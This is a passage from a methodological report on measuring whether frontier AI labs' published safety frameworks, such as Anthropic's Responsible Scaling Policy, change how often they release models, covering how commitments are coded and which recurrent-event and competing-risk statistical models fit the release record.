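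No human other than Zhu coded the changes, a serious limitation that the paper acknowledges. A Claude model made the first pass over 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases, ran the model three more times and re-examined the 249 rows on which any run disagreed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with Zhu was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on its direction. It was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had disclosed the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

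The finding that most changes loosen commitments is therefore better supported than the 64 percent figure. But agreement among models that follow the same codebook shows only that they apply Zhu's rules consistently. Anthropic also made all of these models, and two of the 12 revisions were to its own policy. A few dozen rows coded by independent people would make both findings much more convincing.

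### A commitment partly withdrawn

Anthropic's pause commitment shows that it can be hard to tell when a promise ended. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, the company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

Anthropic had weakened the promise long before 2026. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it wrote that if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

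Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept a narrower commitment to pause. If a model in training matched one that already required the company's stricter security standard, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was in place. Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

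Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made delay depend on competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

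Anthropic's main argument was that one developer cannot control the overall risk. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also reported that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It added that one company might be unable to achieve the protections it had sketched for more capable models, citing as an example a RAND report on protecting model weights that describes the highest security standard as "currently not possible".

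Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking it will make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other's commitments, but that announcing the change was better than quietly ignoring the old text later. The same post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalling that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast.

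Williams and Freund point out that the promise was never unconditional. The first version allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and the second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 is still a real change according to thezvi, because Anthropic used to allow itself an exception when someone else went first and is now willing to go first itself. The critics are right about this, and it matters for coding because the old policy made delay the default, with an exception for competition, whereas version 3.0 makes delay the exception.

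METR lists four further versions, the latest of which, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic has loosened its promises, and the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause.

### Three ways to code a commitment

The simplest coding is a switch that turns on at adoption:

$$x_i(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if lab } i \text{ has a published framework on day } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

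If a binary variable records whether a lab has published a safety framework, two people coding it separately will nearly always agree on its value. But the variable treats Cohere's framework the same as Anthropic's, and it stays at 1 however much a lab later removes from its framework.

A graded score separates strong frameworks from weak ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates each framework on 65 weighted criteria, covering how the developer identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the process. Anthropic scores highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent.

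With a score, the model estimates a hazard ratio per point. Suppose every ten points multiplied the hazard by 0.9. A framework with score $s$ would then multiply it by

$$HR(s) = 0.9^{\,s/10}$$

The formula gives 0.70 for Anthropic, 0.83 for the median framework and 0.92 for Cohere. It assumes that all points affect releases equally, which is hard to believe. A lab could gain many points for measures such as having an executive risk officer or involving internal auditors, without promising to delay a release. The scores also describe the frameworks as they stood at one point in 2025, so the analyst would have to score every earlier and later version.

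The Future of Life Institute grades companies about twice a year, so a score based on its grades could vary over time. But the grades can barely distinguish a company that has a safety framework from one that doesn't. In mid-2026, a panel of experts gave xAI a D for its safety framework and gave Alibaba, which has none, a D minus.

The third coding is a binary variable for an explicit no-release clause. It equals 1 only while the text binds the lab to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. This coding comes closest to capturing how a framework could slow releases, but it requires more judgement. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework prescribed "Do not release" for high-risk models. Version 2, from April 2026, prescribes "Deploy with mitigations" instead. Meta still promises not to deploy such a model externally without strong evidence that the mitigations work, so a coder could defend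 either value for version 2.

The choice between a loose and a strict rule makes a large difference in Anthropic's case. In the next table, the loose rule counts a clause if delay is the default, and the strict rule counts it only if the lab must wait for the full safeguards. The codes and counts are original to this report.

| Period | Version | Yes/no switch | Graded score | No-release clause, loose | No-release clause, strict | Lab-days | Releases |
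|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July to 18 September 2023 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 19 September 2023 to 14 October 2024 | 1.0 | 1 | not scored | 1 | 1 | 392 | 2 |
| 15 October 2024 to 17 December 2025 | 2.0 to 2.2 | 1 | 34 | 1 | 0 | 428 | 6 |
| From 24 February 2026 | 3.0 onwards | 1 | not scored | 0 | 0 | outside the record | outside the record |

Under the yes/no switch, Anthropic made eight releases in 820 days with a framework and none in 70 days without one, so the hazard ratio has no finite estimate. The loose clause gives the same result because it differs from the switch only after the record ends. If the analyst also applies the score of 34 to version 1.0, the graded score equals the switch multiplied by 34, so it adds information only in comparisons between labs.

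Anthropic made two releases in the 392 days when the strict clause was in force and six in the 498 days without it, a rate ratio of 0.42. The difference is more likely due to timing than to the clause's promise to wait, because the clause was in force in 2023 and 2024, before releases sped up across the industry.

The yes/no switch is the best choice for the main analysis because it leaves the least room for later adjustment. The no-release clause belongs in a second analysis. Its rule should be written down in advance, and two people should apply it without looking at the release dates. Otherwise, an analyst who wanted a ratio of 0.42 could find a reasonable-sounding rule that produced it.

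### From a voluntary act to a legal duty

Two sets of rules now limit a lab's choice over adoption, which the discussion so far has treated as voluntary. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must maintain a safety framework, assess it at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

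California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

These duties shrink the comparison group. Two thirds of the lab-days without a framework already come from the four labs that never adopted one, three Chinese and one French. The rest come from the other labs before they adopted theirs, and those labs will add no more. After January 2026, the Californian law requires the large developers it covers to have a framework. Comparing labs with and without frameworks then largely means comparing American labs with Chinese ones, which also differ in regulation and access to advanced chips.

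Adoption also means something different once the law requires it. A lab that publishes a framework because it must may care less about it than one that volunteered, but the threat of a fine could make the same words more binding. An analyst who extends the record beyond 2025 can add a separate variable for days under a legal duty, but the duty reached many of the labs at about the same time, so there will be little variation for estimating its effect.

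It is also becoming harder to tell which labs have a framework and what it contains. The EU Code requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office, so a lab such as Mistral could have one that the public has never seen. Some companies now keep a separate compliance framework for legal purposes. Anthropic issued one in December 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its security audit commitments from its main policy into the compliance framework, and had withdrawn three earlier versions of that framework from the site that hosts it. A coder who reads only the main policy would record the audit commitments as dropped.

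## Fitting a model of repeated releases

Once releases and adoptions are dated, the analyst can estimate the hazard ratio with a recurrent-event model. Most such models come from medicine, where one patient may have several infections, seizures or heart attacks. The models estimate somewhat different quantities, so *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* (Duoerkongjiang, Zapf and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing one based on the question being asked.

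For AI labs, the models differ mainly in which labs they compare at each release. The worked examples below are original calculations from the December 2025 event table and date a framework's adoption to its first publication. Like the earlier raw ratios, they don't estimate the effect of a framework.

### One row for each stretch of time

A data table with one row per gap can't represent a framework that a lab adopts partway through a gap. The usual solution is to start a new row whenever something changes. Each row then covers a stretch of days on which the lab's framework status stays the same, and it ends with a release, an adoption or the end of the record. These are some of the rows for Anthropic and Meta:

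| Lab | Start | Stop | Release at stop | Framework | Gap number | Days since last release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 Jul 2023 | 19 Sep 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 70 |
| Anthropic | 19 Sep 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 to 233 |
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 112 |
| Meta | 23 Jul 2024 | 3 Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 to 195 |
| Meta | 3 Feb 2025 | 5 Apr 2025 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 195 to 256 |
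| Meta | 5 Apr 2025 | 17 Dec 2025 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 to 256 |

Anthropic's first gap takes two rows because the company adopted its framework on day 70. The first row ends without a release, and the second ends with Claude 3 Opus. Meta's last row is an open gap. The full record has 59 rows, one for each of the 54 gaps and five more for the labs that adopted a framework partway through a gap.

Standard software reads this layout directly. *Inverse Probability Weighting for Recurrent Event Models* (2025) gives the command in the statistics language R as `coxph(Surv(start, stop, status) ~ covariates, data)`. Here, "status" is the release column. *Exploring different subtypes of recurrent event Cox-regression models* (2025) uses the same layout outside medicine, for borrowers who default on a loan more than once.

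### Days before adoption

The split at adoption prevents an error that epidemiologists call immortal time bias. *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) defines immortal time as a span of observation in which the outcome could not occur, because of how the researcher defined exposure. Suppose a study follows patients from the day they leave hospital and classes anyone who later fills a prescription as treated. Patients who die before filling one count as untreated, so every treated patient survived at least that long, and the drug appears to save lives even if it has no effect.

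The error can be large. Catalog of Bias' *Immortal time bias* describes studies of corticosteroids that reported a rate ratio of 0.66 in favour of treatment. When a later analysis moved the waiting time to the untreated group, the ratio rose to 0.79. The bias grows in proportion to the misclassified time.

An analyst of AI releases would make the same mistake by classifying each whole gap by the lab's status on the day the gap ended. If a lab adopts a framework during a gap, the gap must have lasted at least until the adoption date, and a long gap is more likely to contain that date than a short one. In the event table, the five gaps in which a lab adopted a framework average 219 days, and the other 40 completed gaps average 111. Of the 1,097 days in those five gaps, 696 came before adoption.

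| Treatment of the days before adoption | With a framework | Without a framework | Raw hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each gap at adoption | 27 releases in 2,756 lab-days | 18 in 3,693 | 2.01 |
| Class each gap by its last day | 27 in 3,452 | 18 in 2,997 | 1.30 |
| Class each adopter as having a framework throughout | 30 in 3,967 | 15 in 2,482 | 1.25 |

Both mistakes count slow days from before adoption as days with a framework, which makes frameworks appear to slow releases more than they otherwise would. In the last row, the days before adoption aren't strictly immortal time, since Meta made three releases in them, but the misclassification biases the estimate in the same direction.

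### A constant rate

The simplest recurrent-event model is Poisson regression. Let $\lambda_i(t)$ be the hazard of lab $i$ on calendar date $t$, let $Y_i(t)$ equal 1 while the lab is under observation and 0 otherwise, and let $x_i(t)$ be the yes/no switch for a published framework. The model is

$$\lambda_i(t) = Y_i(t)\,\lambda_0\,e^{\beta x_i(t)}$$

The baseline rate $\lambda_0$ is the same for every lab and every date, and $e^\beta$ is the hazard ratio. With one yes/no variable, the estimate of $e^\beta$ is the raw hazard ratio. The model compares all lab-days, whatever their dates. It assumes that a lab's release rate changes only when its status changes, and that one release doesn't affect the timing of the next.

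Comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before and after adoption shows what can go wrong. The three labs made no releases in their 441 lab-days before adoption (279, 70 and 92, respectively). They made 24 in the 2,129 lab-days after adoption, or 23 if Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, launched a day apart, count as one.

The estimated ratio is therefore infinite, with an exact 95 percent interval from about 1.25 to infinity. If each release had been equally likely to fall on any of the 2,570 days, the chance of none falling before adoption would have been about 1 in 90. Taken naively, this is good evidence that safety frameworks speed up releases.

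The estimate is fragile. Adding the one earlier Anthropic release in the September 2026 data lowers the ratio from infinity to 5. But the main problem is again calendar time, since all the days before adoption fall between March 2023 and May 2024, before releases sped up.

Rea, Morabito and colleagues (2024) simulated this problem in *The hazard of using the Poisson model*. Everyone in their data started unexposed, some people became exposed later, and exposure reduced the hazard by 25 percent. When the underlying hazard was constant, the Poisson model recovered the true ratio of 0.75. When the hazard rose over time, the model returned 1.08, and with a steeper rise it returned 1.61, so exposure appeared to speed up events that it actually slowed.

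The same thing happened with their real data on women who took antibiotics in the last three months of pregnancy. The Poisson model associated the drugs with a 73 percent higher risk of having a baby who was small for its gestational age. A model that let the baseline risk change during pregnancy found no association. AI labs resemble these patients because they all start without a framework and most of their releases come late in the record. Rea and colleagues recommend either dividing the record into periods with a roughly constant rate or using a model that leaves the baseline rate unspecified.

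### Comparing labs on the same day

Andersen and Gill (1982), in *Cox's Regression Model for Counting Processes*, took the second course. They extended Cox regression, the standard method for a single event such as death, to events that recur:

$$\lambda_i(t) = Y_i(t)\,\lambda_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i(t)}$$

The only change from the Poisson model is that the baseline $\lambda_0(t)$ can now take any shape over the calendar. The analyst doesn't have to estimate that shape to get the hazard ratio. Given that some lab made a release on date $t$, the probability that it was lab $i$ is

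$$\frac{\lambda_i(t)}{\sum_j \lambda_j(t)} = \frac{e^{\beta x_i(t)}}{\sum_j Y_j(t)\,e^{\beta x_j(t)}}$$

because $\lambda_0(t)$ cancels. Multiplying these probabilities over all releases gives the partial likelihood, and the estimate of $\beta$ is the value that makes it largest. An industry-wide acceleration cancels as well, since each release is set only against what other labs did on the same date.

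The labs in the sum are the risk set. In this hazard model, the risk set contains every lab under observation on that date, regardless of how many AI models the lab has released or how recently. According to *Systematic review of methods used in prediction models with recurrent event data*, this hazard model is the most common in the review's field, used in 152 of the 301 studies.

Andersen and Gill also require that each variable's value on a given date depend only on what happened before that date, so a lab's status can't depend on a model it releases later. They also assume that no two events happen at the same moment. This assumption fails in the event table on 9 April and 29 September 2025, when two labs made releases on the same day, but software has good approximations for a few ties.

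For the three labs above, only three of the 24 releases provide evidence about frameworks under this model. Those three (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) came while Google DeepMind still had no framework. By the time of the other 21, all three labs had one, so there was nothing to compare. If frameworks made no difference, the chance that all three releases would come from the two labs with frameworks is $(2/3)^3$, or about 30 percent, rather than the 1 in 90 it first appeared to be.

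The model can also be fitted to all nine labs by hand. The next table groups the releases by how many labs of each kind were in the risk set.

| Releases dated | Labs with a framework | Labs without | Releases by labs with | Releases by labs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 26 February to 13 May 2024 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 23 May to 18 November 2024 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
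| 17 December 2024 to 25 January 2025 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 February to 9 July 2025 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 25 July to 11 December 2025 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Suppose row $k$ has $d_k$ releases in total, with $n_{1k}$ labs with a framework and $n_{0k}$ without. At the best-fitting hazard ratio $r$, the expected number of releases by labs with a framework equals the actual number, 27:

$$\sum_k d_k\,\frac{n_{1k}\,r}{n_{1k}\,r + n_{0k}} = 27$$

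The solution is about 1.7, with a 95 percent interval from 0.93 to 3.2 if the releases are independent. The Poisson ratio for the same record is 2.0, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.7. So part of the raw difference was due to the calendar, and the rest could be due to chance.

A simpler way to control for calendar time is to pick a period in which no lab changed status. From 10 February 2025, when xAI published its draft, to the end of the record on 17 December, each lab contributes 310 lab-days.

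| Lab | Framework | Releases | Lab-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | 5 | 310 |
| Anthropic | yes | 5 | 310 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | 3 | 310 |
| xAI | yes | 2 | 310 |
| Meta | yes | 1 | 310 |
| Alibaba | no | 3 | 310 |
| DeepSeek | no | 2 | 310 |
| Mistral | no | 1 | 310 |

The five adopters made 16 releases in 1,550 lab-days and the other three labs made 6 in 930. The rate ratio and its interval are

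$$\frac{16/1550}{6/930} = 1.6, \qquad 1.6 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/16 + 1/6}} = 0.63 \text{ to } 4.1$$

The interval again assumes independent releases. The Andersen–Gill estimate is also exactly 1.6, because the risk set for every release contains the same five adopters and three other labs. Moonshot isn't included because its record starts only in July, but adding it leaves the ratio at 1.6. Dating xAI's framework from its finished version lowers the ratio to 1.4.

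This comparison is fairer than the one before and after adoption, but it doesn't estimate the effect of adoption either. The whole difference comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three adopters made 6 releases in 930 lab-days, and so did the three labs without frameworks. The ratio of 1.6 therefore reflects only the already known fact that OpenAI and Anthropic release often.

### Time since the last release

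In the basic Andersen–Gill model, a lab's hazard doesn't depend on the time since its last release. The full record shows how unrealistic this is.

| Days since last release | Lab-days | Releases | Releases per 100 lab-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 1,559 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 31 to 60 | 1,407 | 7 | 0.50 |
| 61 to 90 | 1,088 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 91 to 120 | 746 | 10 | 1.34 |
| More than 120 | 1,649 | 17 | 1.03 |

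The single release in the first row comes from the doubtful pair of Gemini 1.5 entries. The hazard rises for about four months and then falls slightly, probably because the labs that haven't released again by then are mostly slow ones.

An analyst can build this pattern into the model by using a different clock, one that restarts at each release. *Simulating recurrent events that mimic actual data* (2015) gives the formulas for both clocks. If $u_i(t)$ is the number of days since lab $i$'s last release, the version with the restarting clock is

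$$\lambda_i(t) = Y_i(t)\,h_0(u_i(t))\,e^{\beta x_i(t)}$$

The risk set depends on how we measure time. If we count days since the developer's previous release, the hazard model compares the 65-day gap before GPT-5.2 to every other gap that lasted at least 65 days, including OpenAI's wait after GPT-4 in 2023. This accounts for the time needed to build a model, but it mixes gaps from slow and fast years, which brings back the bias from changes in release pace over calendar time.

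Calendar time and time since the previous release both matter for AI labs, so a sensible comparison holds both fixed. The next table groups the releases from February to December 2025 by the time since each lab's previous release.

| Days since last release | Five adopters | Three other labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 0 releases in 458 lab-days | 0 in 203 |
| 31 to 60 | 4 in 409 | 0 in 240 |
| 61 to 90 | 6 in 255 | 2 in 197 |
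| 91 to 120 | 3 in 158 | 1 in 124 |
| More than 120 | 3 in 270 | 3 in 166 |

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the comparisons within the rows into one ratio of 1.8, with an interval from 0.73 to 4.7. This ratio is higher than 1.6 because labs with frequent releases spend more of their time just after a release, when the hazard is close to zero. The adopters spent 30 percent of their days in the first row, compared with 22 percent for the other labs.

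For the full record, an analyst can get the same result by keeping the calendar as the clock and adding the time since the last release as a variable:

$$\lambda_i(t) = Y_i(t)\,\lambda_0(t)\,\exp\left(\beta x_i(t) + \gamma_{b(u_i(t))}\right)$$

Here $b(u)$ is the row of the table that $u$ falls into, and each row has its own coefficient $\gamma$. This is the best choice for the main analysis. It needs a few more coefficients, which is a drawback with only 45 releases, so three rows may be better than five.

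### Separate baselines for each release number

Prentice, Williams and Peterson (1981), in *On the Regression-Analysis of Multivariate Failure Time Data*, let the baseline hazard depend on how many events a subject has already had. Their approach makes sense for heart attacks, since a first one may make a second more likely. Their model comes in two versions. In total time, the hazard during a lab's $j$th gap is

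$$\lambda_{ij}(t) = \lambda_{0j}(t)\,e^{\beta x_i(t)}$$

and in gap time it is

$$\lambda_{ij}(t) = h_{0j}(t - t_{i,j-1})\,e^{\beta x_i(t)}$$

where $t_{i,j-1}$ is the date of the release that began the gap. In total time, the risk set for a release that ends a $j$th gap contains the labs that are in their own $j$th gap on the same date. In gap time, it contains the labs whose $j$th gap lasted at least as many days, whatever the date. For the gap-time version, Ozga, Kieser and Rauch (2018), in *A systematic comparison of recurrent event models for application to composite endpoints*, set every start time in the data to zero. A row split at adoption is an exception and has to keep its place in the gap, as in the last column of the layout table above.

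These risk sets are too small for a study of AI labs. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 ended its eighth gap. Anthropic was in its seventh, and no other lab had got that far, so the total-time model has nothing to compare the release with. The gap-time model does a little better, but from the eighth gap onwards it compares only OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had frameworks by then, so the last four releases add nothing to the estimate. Prentice and colleagues wrote that their methods are useful when there are many subjects.

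A lab's release number also means less than a patient's number of heart attacks, because it depends on when the record starts and which models Epoch happened to score.

Grouping labs by their number of earlier releases can also create bias. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A new method for dealing with collider bias in the PWP model*, explain this with a trial in which a treatment prevents events and high body weight causes them. Treated patients who have a first event anyway tend to be heavier than untreated patients who have one, so among patients at risk of a second event, the treated group is heavier even though treatment was assigned at random. Similarly, if frameworks slow releases, a lab that reaches its eighth gap despite having a framework is probably fast for some other reason, such as money or staff. Comparing it with other labs that have reached that gap would hide some of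 the slowdown.

Simulations differ on how much the choice between these models matters. Ozga and colleagues found that the Andersen–Gill and Prentice–Williams–Peterson models gave similar results across a range of trial scenarios. Shi and colleagues simulated trials in which the baseline hazard changed with each event, and found that each of the usual models had some bias, too many false positives or low power. Their smallest trials had 100 patients, far more than the number of AI labs.

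The gaps between AI releases get shorter as the release number rises, which resembles the simulations by Shi and colleagues. But later releases also have later calendar dates, so a baseline hazard that varies freely with calendar time already captures much of the change. The gap-time version is still worth running as a check on the first few gaps, which most of the labs have completed.

### The average number of releases

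The models so far describe the hazard given a lab's history, and their usual standard errors are right only if the model describes that history correctly. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2000), in *Semiparametric regression for the mean and rate functions of recurrent events*, justified a less demanding approach, now known as the Lin–Wei–Yang–Ying model. It describes only the average number of events:

$$E[dN_i(t) \mid x_i(t)] = e^{\beta x_i(t)}\,d\mu_0(t)$$

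$N_i(t)$ is the number of releases by lab $i$ up to date $t$, and $\mu_0(t)$ is the number an average lab without a framework would have made by then. The ratio $e^\beta$ compares the average release rates of labs with and without a framework. One release can affect the chance of the next in any way, as long as the labs are independent of each other and the ratio stays constant.

This model uses the same risk set as Andersen–Gill and, with the same variables, gives the same estimate, so only the standard error differs. A robust, or "sandwich", formula measures how much the labs' totals vary around the model's predictions, so it treats each lab, rather than each release, as the independent unit. Zhang and Hattori (2026) warn in *Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events* that ignoring dependence between one subject's events can produce too many false positives.

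In the comparison from February to December 2025, however, the robust interval is 0.85 to 3.0, narrower than the 0.63 to 4.1 above. This isn't stronger evidence, because the formula estimates the variation among labs without frameworks from only three totals, 3, 2 and 1, which happen to be close together. Robust formulas tend to understate uncertainty when there are few subjects, so the wider interval is safer to report.

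| Model | What it compares at each release | Main assumption | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson rate | All lab-days in the record | Constant baseline rate | Are releases more frequent on days with a framework? |
| Andersen–Gill | All labs under observation on that date | Past releases matter only through the recorded variables | On a given date, is a lab with a framework less likely to release? |
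| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, total time | Labs in the same-numbered gap on that date | A separate calendar baseline for each gap number | Is it less likely to release on a given date than a lab with as many earlier releases? |
| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, gap time | Same-numbered gaps that lasted at least as long | A separate baseline for each gap number, unaffected by the date | Is it less likely to release after the same wait and as many earlier releases? |
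| Lin–Wei–Yang–Ying | All labs under observation on that date | Constant ratio of average rates | Does a lab with a framework make fewer releases on average? |

The question in the last row is closest to what most people mean when they ask whether frameworks slow releases. The Andersen–Gill model with time since the last release addresses a narrower question, about labs that have waited equally long, but it describes the release process better. Researchers could reasonably report both analyses, choosing the main one in advance.

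### Effects that change during a gap

Each of these models estimates a single ratio, which is meaningful only if a framework multiplies the hazard by about the same factor throughout (the proportional-hazards assumption). The split at adoption solves a separate problem, that a lab's status changes over time. *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model* (Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson, 2026) likewise treats variables that change over time separately from coefficients that change over time.

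A minimum testing period would break the assumption. It lowers the hazard early in a gap, when a lab that wants to release quickly has to wait, and leaves it unchanged later, when testing is complete. If the effect stops at day $m$, the hazard ratio is

$$HR(u) = \begin{cases} e^{\beta_1} & \text{if } u \le m \\ e^{\beta_2} & \text{if } u > m \end{cases}$$

with $\beta_1$ below zero and $\beta_2$ equal to zero. Suppose a lab's hazard is a constant 1/60 per day and testing halves it for the first 30 days of each gap. The average gap grows from 60 days to

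$$120 - 60e^{-1/4} \approx 73$$

The average gaps give a single ratio of 60/73, or 0.82, which is wrong for both parts of the gap. It also can't be applied to other labs. In the event table, only one release in 45 came within 30 days of the previous one, so halving the hazard during those 30 days would have changed almost nothing.

To estimate the two ratios separately, the analyst splits every row that crosses day $m$ and uses one coefficient for the time before that day and another for the time after. *Start Stop Coding of Time Dependent Covariates* uses this method for kidney patients, where the way doctors place a catheter may affect the risk of infection at first but not later.

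The standard check for a changing ratio uses Schoenfeld residuals. For each release, the analyst takes the framework status of the lab that made it (1 or 0) and subtracts the average the model expects for the risk set. In the 2025 comparison, with its ratio of 1.6, that average is

$$\frac{5 \times 1.6}{5 \times 1.6 + 3} = 0.73$$

A release by an adopter therefore has a residual of 0.27, and a release by another lab has a residual of −0.73. The analyst plots the residuals against the days since the last release. The residuals show no trend if the ratio is constant, but they start low and rise if a testing period makes adopters less likely to release early on.

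The 2025 releases show the opposite trend. Up to day 90 of a gap, the adopters made 10 releases in 1,122 lab-days and the other labs made 2 in 640, a release-rate ratio of 2.9. After day 90, the adopters made 6 in 428 and the other labs made 4 in 290, a ratio of 1.0. But the early ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 20 times the late one, so the data can't show whether the ratio changes. With only 22 releases, passing the check would also be weak evidence that the ratio is constant.

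The analyst should therefore take $m$ from the text of the frameworks, for example from a stated testing period, before looking at the releases. If the ratio changes over time, a single figure can be misleading. Duoerkongjiang and colleagues note that the Lin–Wei–Yang–Ying estimate is then not a simple average of the ratios at different times. Reporting the early and late release rates separately avoids the problem.

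## Handling models that are cancelled, restricted or renamed

The event table contains only models that labs released. Labs also train models that they cancel, offer only to selected customers or keep for their own staff, and a safety framework could change how often they do so. If a framework led a lab to cancel one model in three and release the rest as before, a study of released models would miss that effect.

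### Two clocks

A candidate model is a trained model that a lab might release, restrict or cancel. Its clock starts when training finishes and stops when the lab releases the model, limits it to selected users, decides to keep it for internal use or cancels it. Hazard models of repeated releases use a separate clock for each lab, which runs from one major release to the next.

When a lab cancels a candidate model, the candidate's clock stops but the lab's clock keeps running. OpenAI's clock kept running after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 counted 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. The gap is shorter if one of the smaller models OpenAI released in between counts as major.

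On the candidate's clock, cancellation is a competing risk, an event that prevents the one under study. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of death from heart disease, after which a patient cannot die of prostate cancer. On the lab's clock, cancellation is not a competing risk, because the lab can still release another model. The analyst should therefore keep counting the lab's gap between releases after a cancellation. Censoring the gap on the day of the cancellation would discard the extra waiting that the framework may have caused.

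### Three ways to measure a candidate's chances

Let $T$ be the months from the end of training to a candidate's first outcome, and let $D$ be that outcome, either release ($R$) or cancellation ($C$). The cause-specific hazard of release is

$$h_R(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t + \Delta,\ D = R \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta}$$

The hazard of release measures how fast a lab releases the candidates that are still waiting. The hazard of cancellation, $h_C(t)$, has the same form.

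The cumulative incidence of release is the share of all candidates that the lab has released by month $t$:

$$F_R(t) = P(T \le t,\ D = R) = \int_0^t h_R(s)\,S(s)\,ds, \qquad S(s) = \exp\left(-\int_0^s \left[h_R(v) + h_C(v)\right]dv\right)$$

Here $S(s)$ is the share of models still waiting at month $s$. It depends on both hazards, so a lab that cancels more of its models will release a smaller share even if $h_R$ stays the same.

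The statisticians Fine and Gray proposed another rate in 1999, the subdistribution hazard:

$$\tilde{h}_R(t) = -\frac{d}{dt}\log\left(1 - F_R(t)\right)$$

This is the rate of release among all candidates that the lab has not released, including those it has cancelled. Keeping cancelled models in the risk set seems strange, since the lab can no longer release them. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, explain the rate through a simple identity:

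$$\tilde{h}_R(t) = h_R(t)\,\frac{S(t)}{1 - F_R(t)}$$

The fraction is the share of unreleased candidates that are still waiting. It starts at 1 and falls as cancelled models accumulate. This risk set is odd, but it gives a rate from which the analyst can calculate the share released without knowing $h_C$. The analyst can use this rate to study how a framework changes the share of models that reach the public.

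### A framework that only cancels models

In this invented example, a lab releases its waiting candidates at a constant hazard of 0.30 per month, with or without a framework. The framework raises the cancellation hazard from 0.05 to 0.15. For constant hazards, Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give the cumulative incidence as

$$F_R(t) = \frac{h_R}{h_R + h_C}\left(1 - e^{-(h_R + h_C)t}\right)$$

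The first factor, $h_R/(h_R + h_C)$, is the share of candidates that the lab ever releases. The mean wait among released models is $1/(h_R + h_C)$.

| | No framework | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Release hazard per month | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cancellation hazard per month | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Released within six months | 75% | 62% |
| Cancelled within six months | 13% | 31% |
| Ever released | 86% | 67% |
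| Mean wait among released models | 2.9 months | 2.2 months |

The framework did not speed up any releases, but an analyst who saw only the released models would conclude that it had cut the wait by about a fifth. A model that needs six months to reach release can be cancelled at any time in those six months, so a higher cancellation hazard removes mostly slow models from the sample.

The lab's clock can move the other way. Suppose the lab needs three months to train each candidate and starts the next one only after releasing or cancelling the last. Its average gap between releases is

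$$\left(3 + \frac{1}{h_R + h_C}\right) \times \frac{h_R + h_C}{h_R}$$

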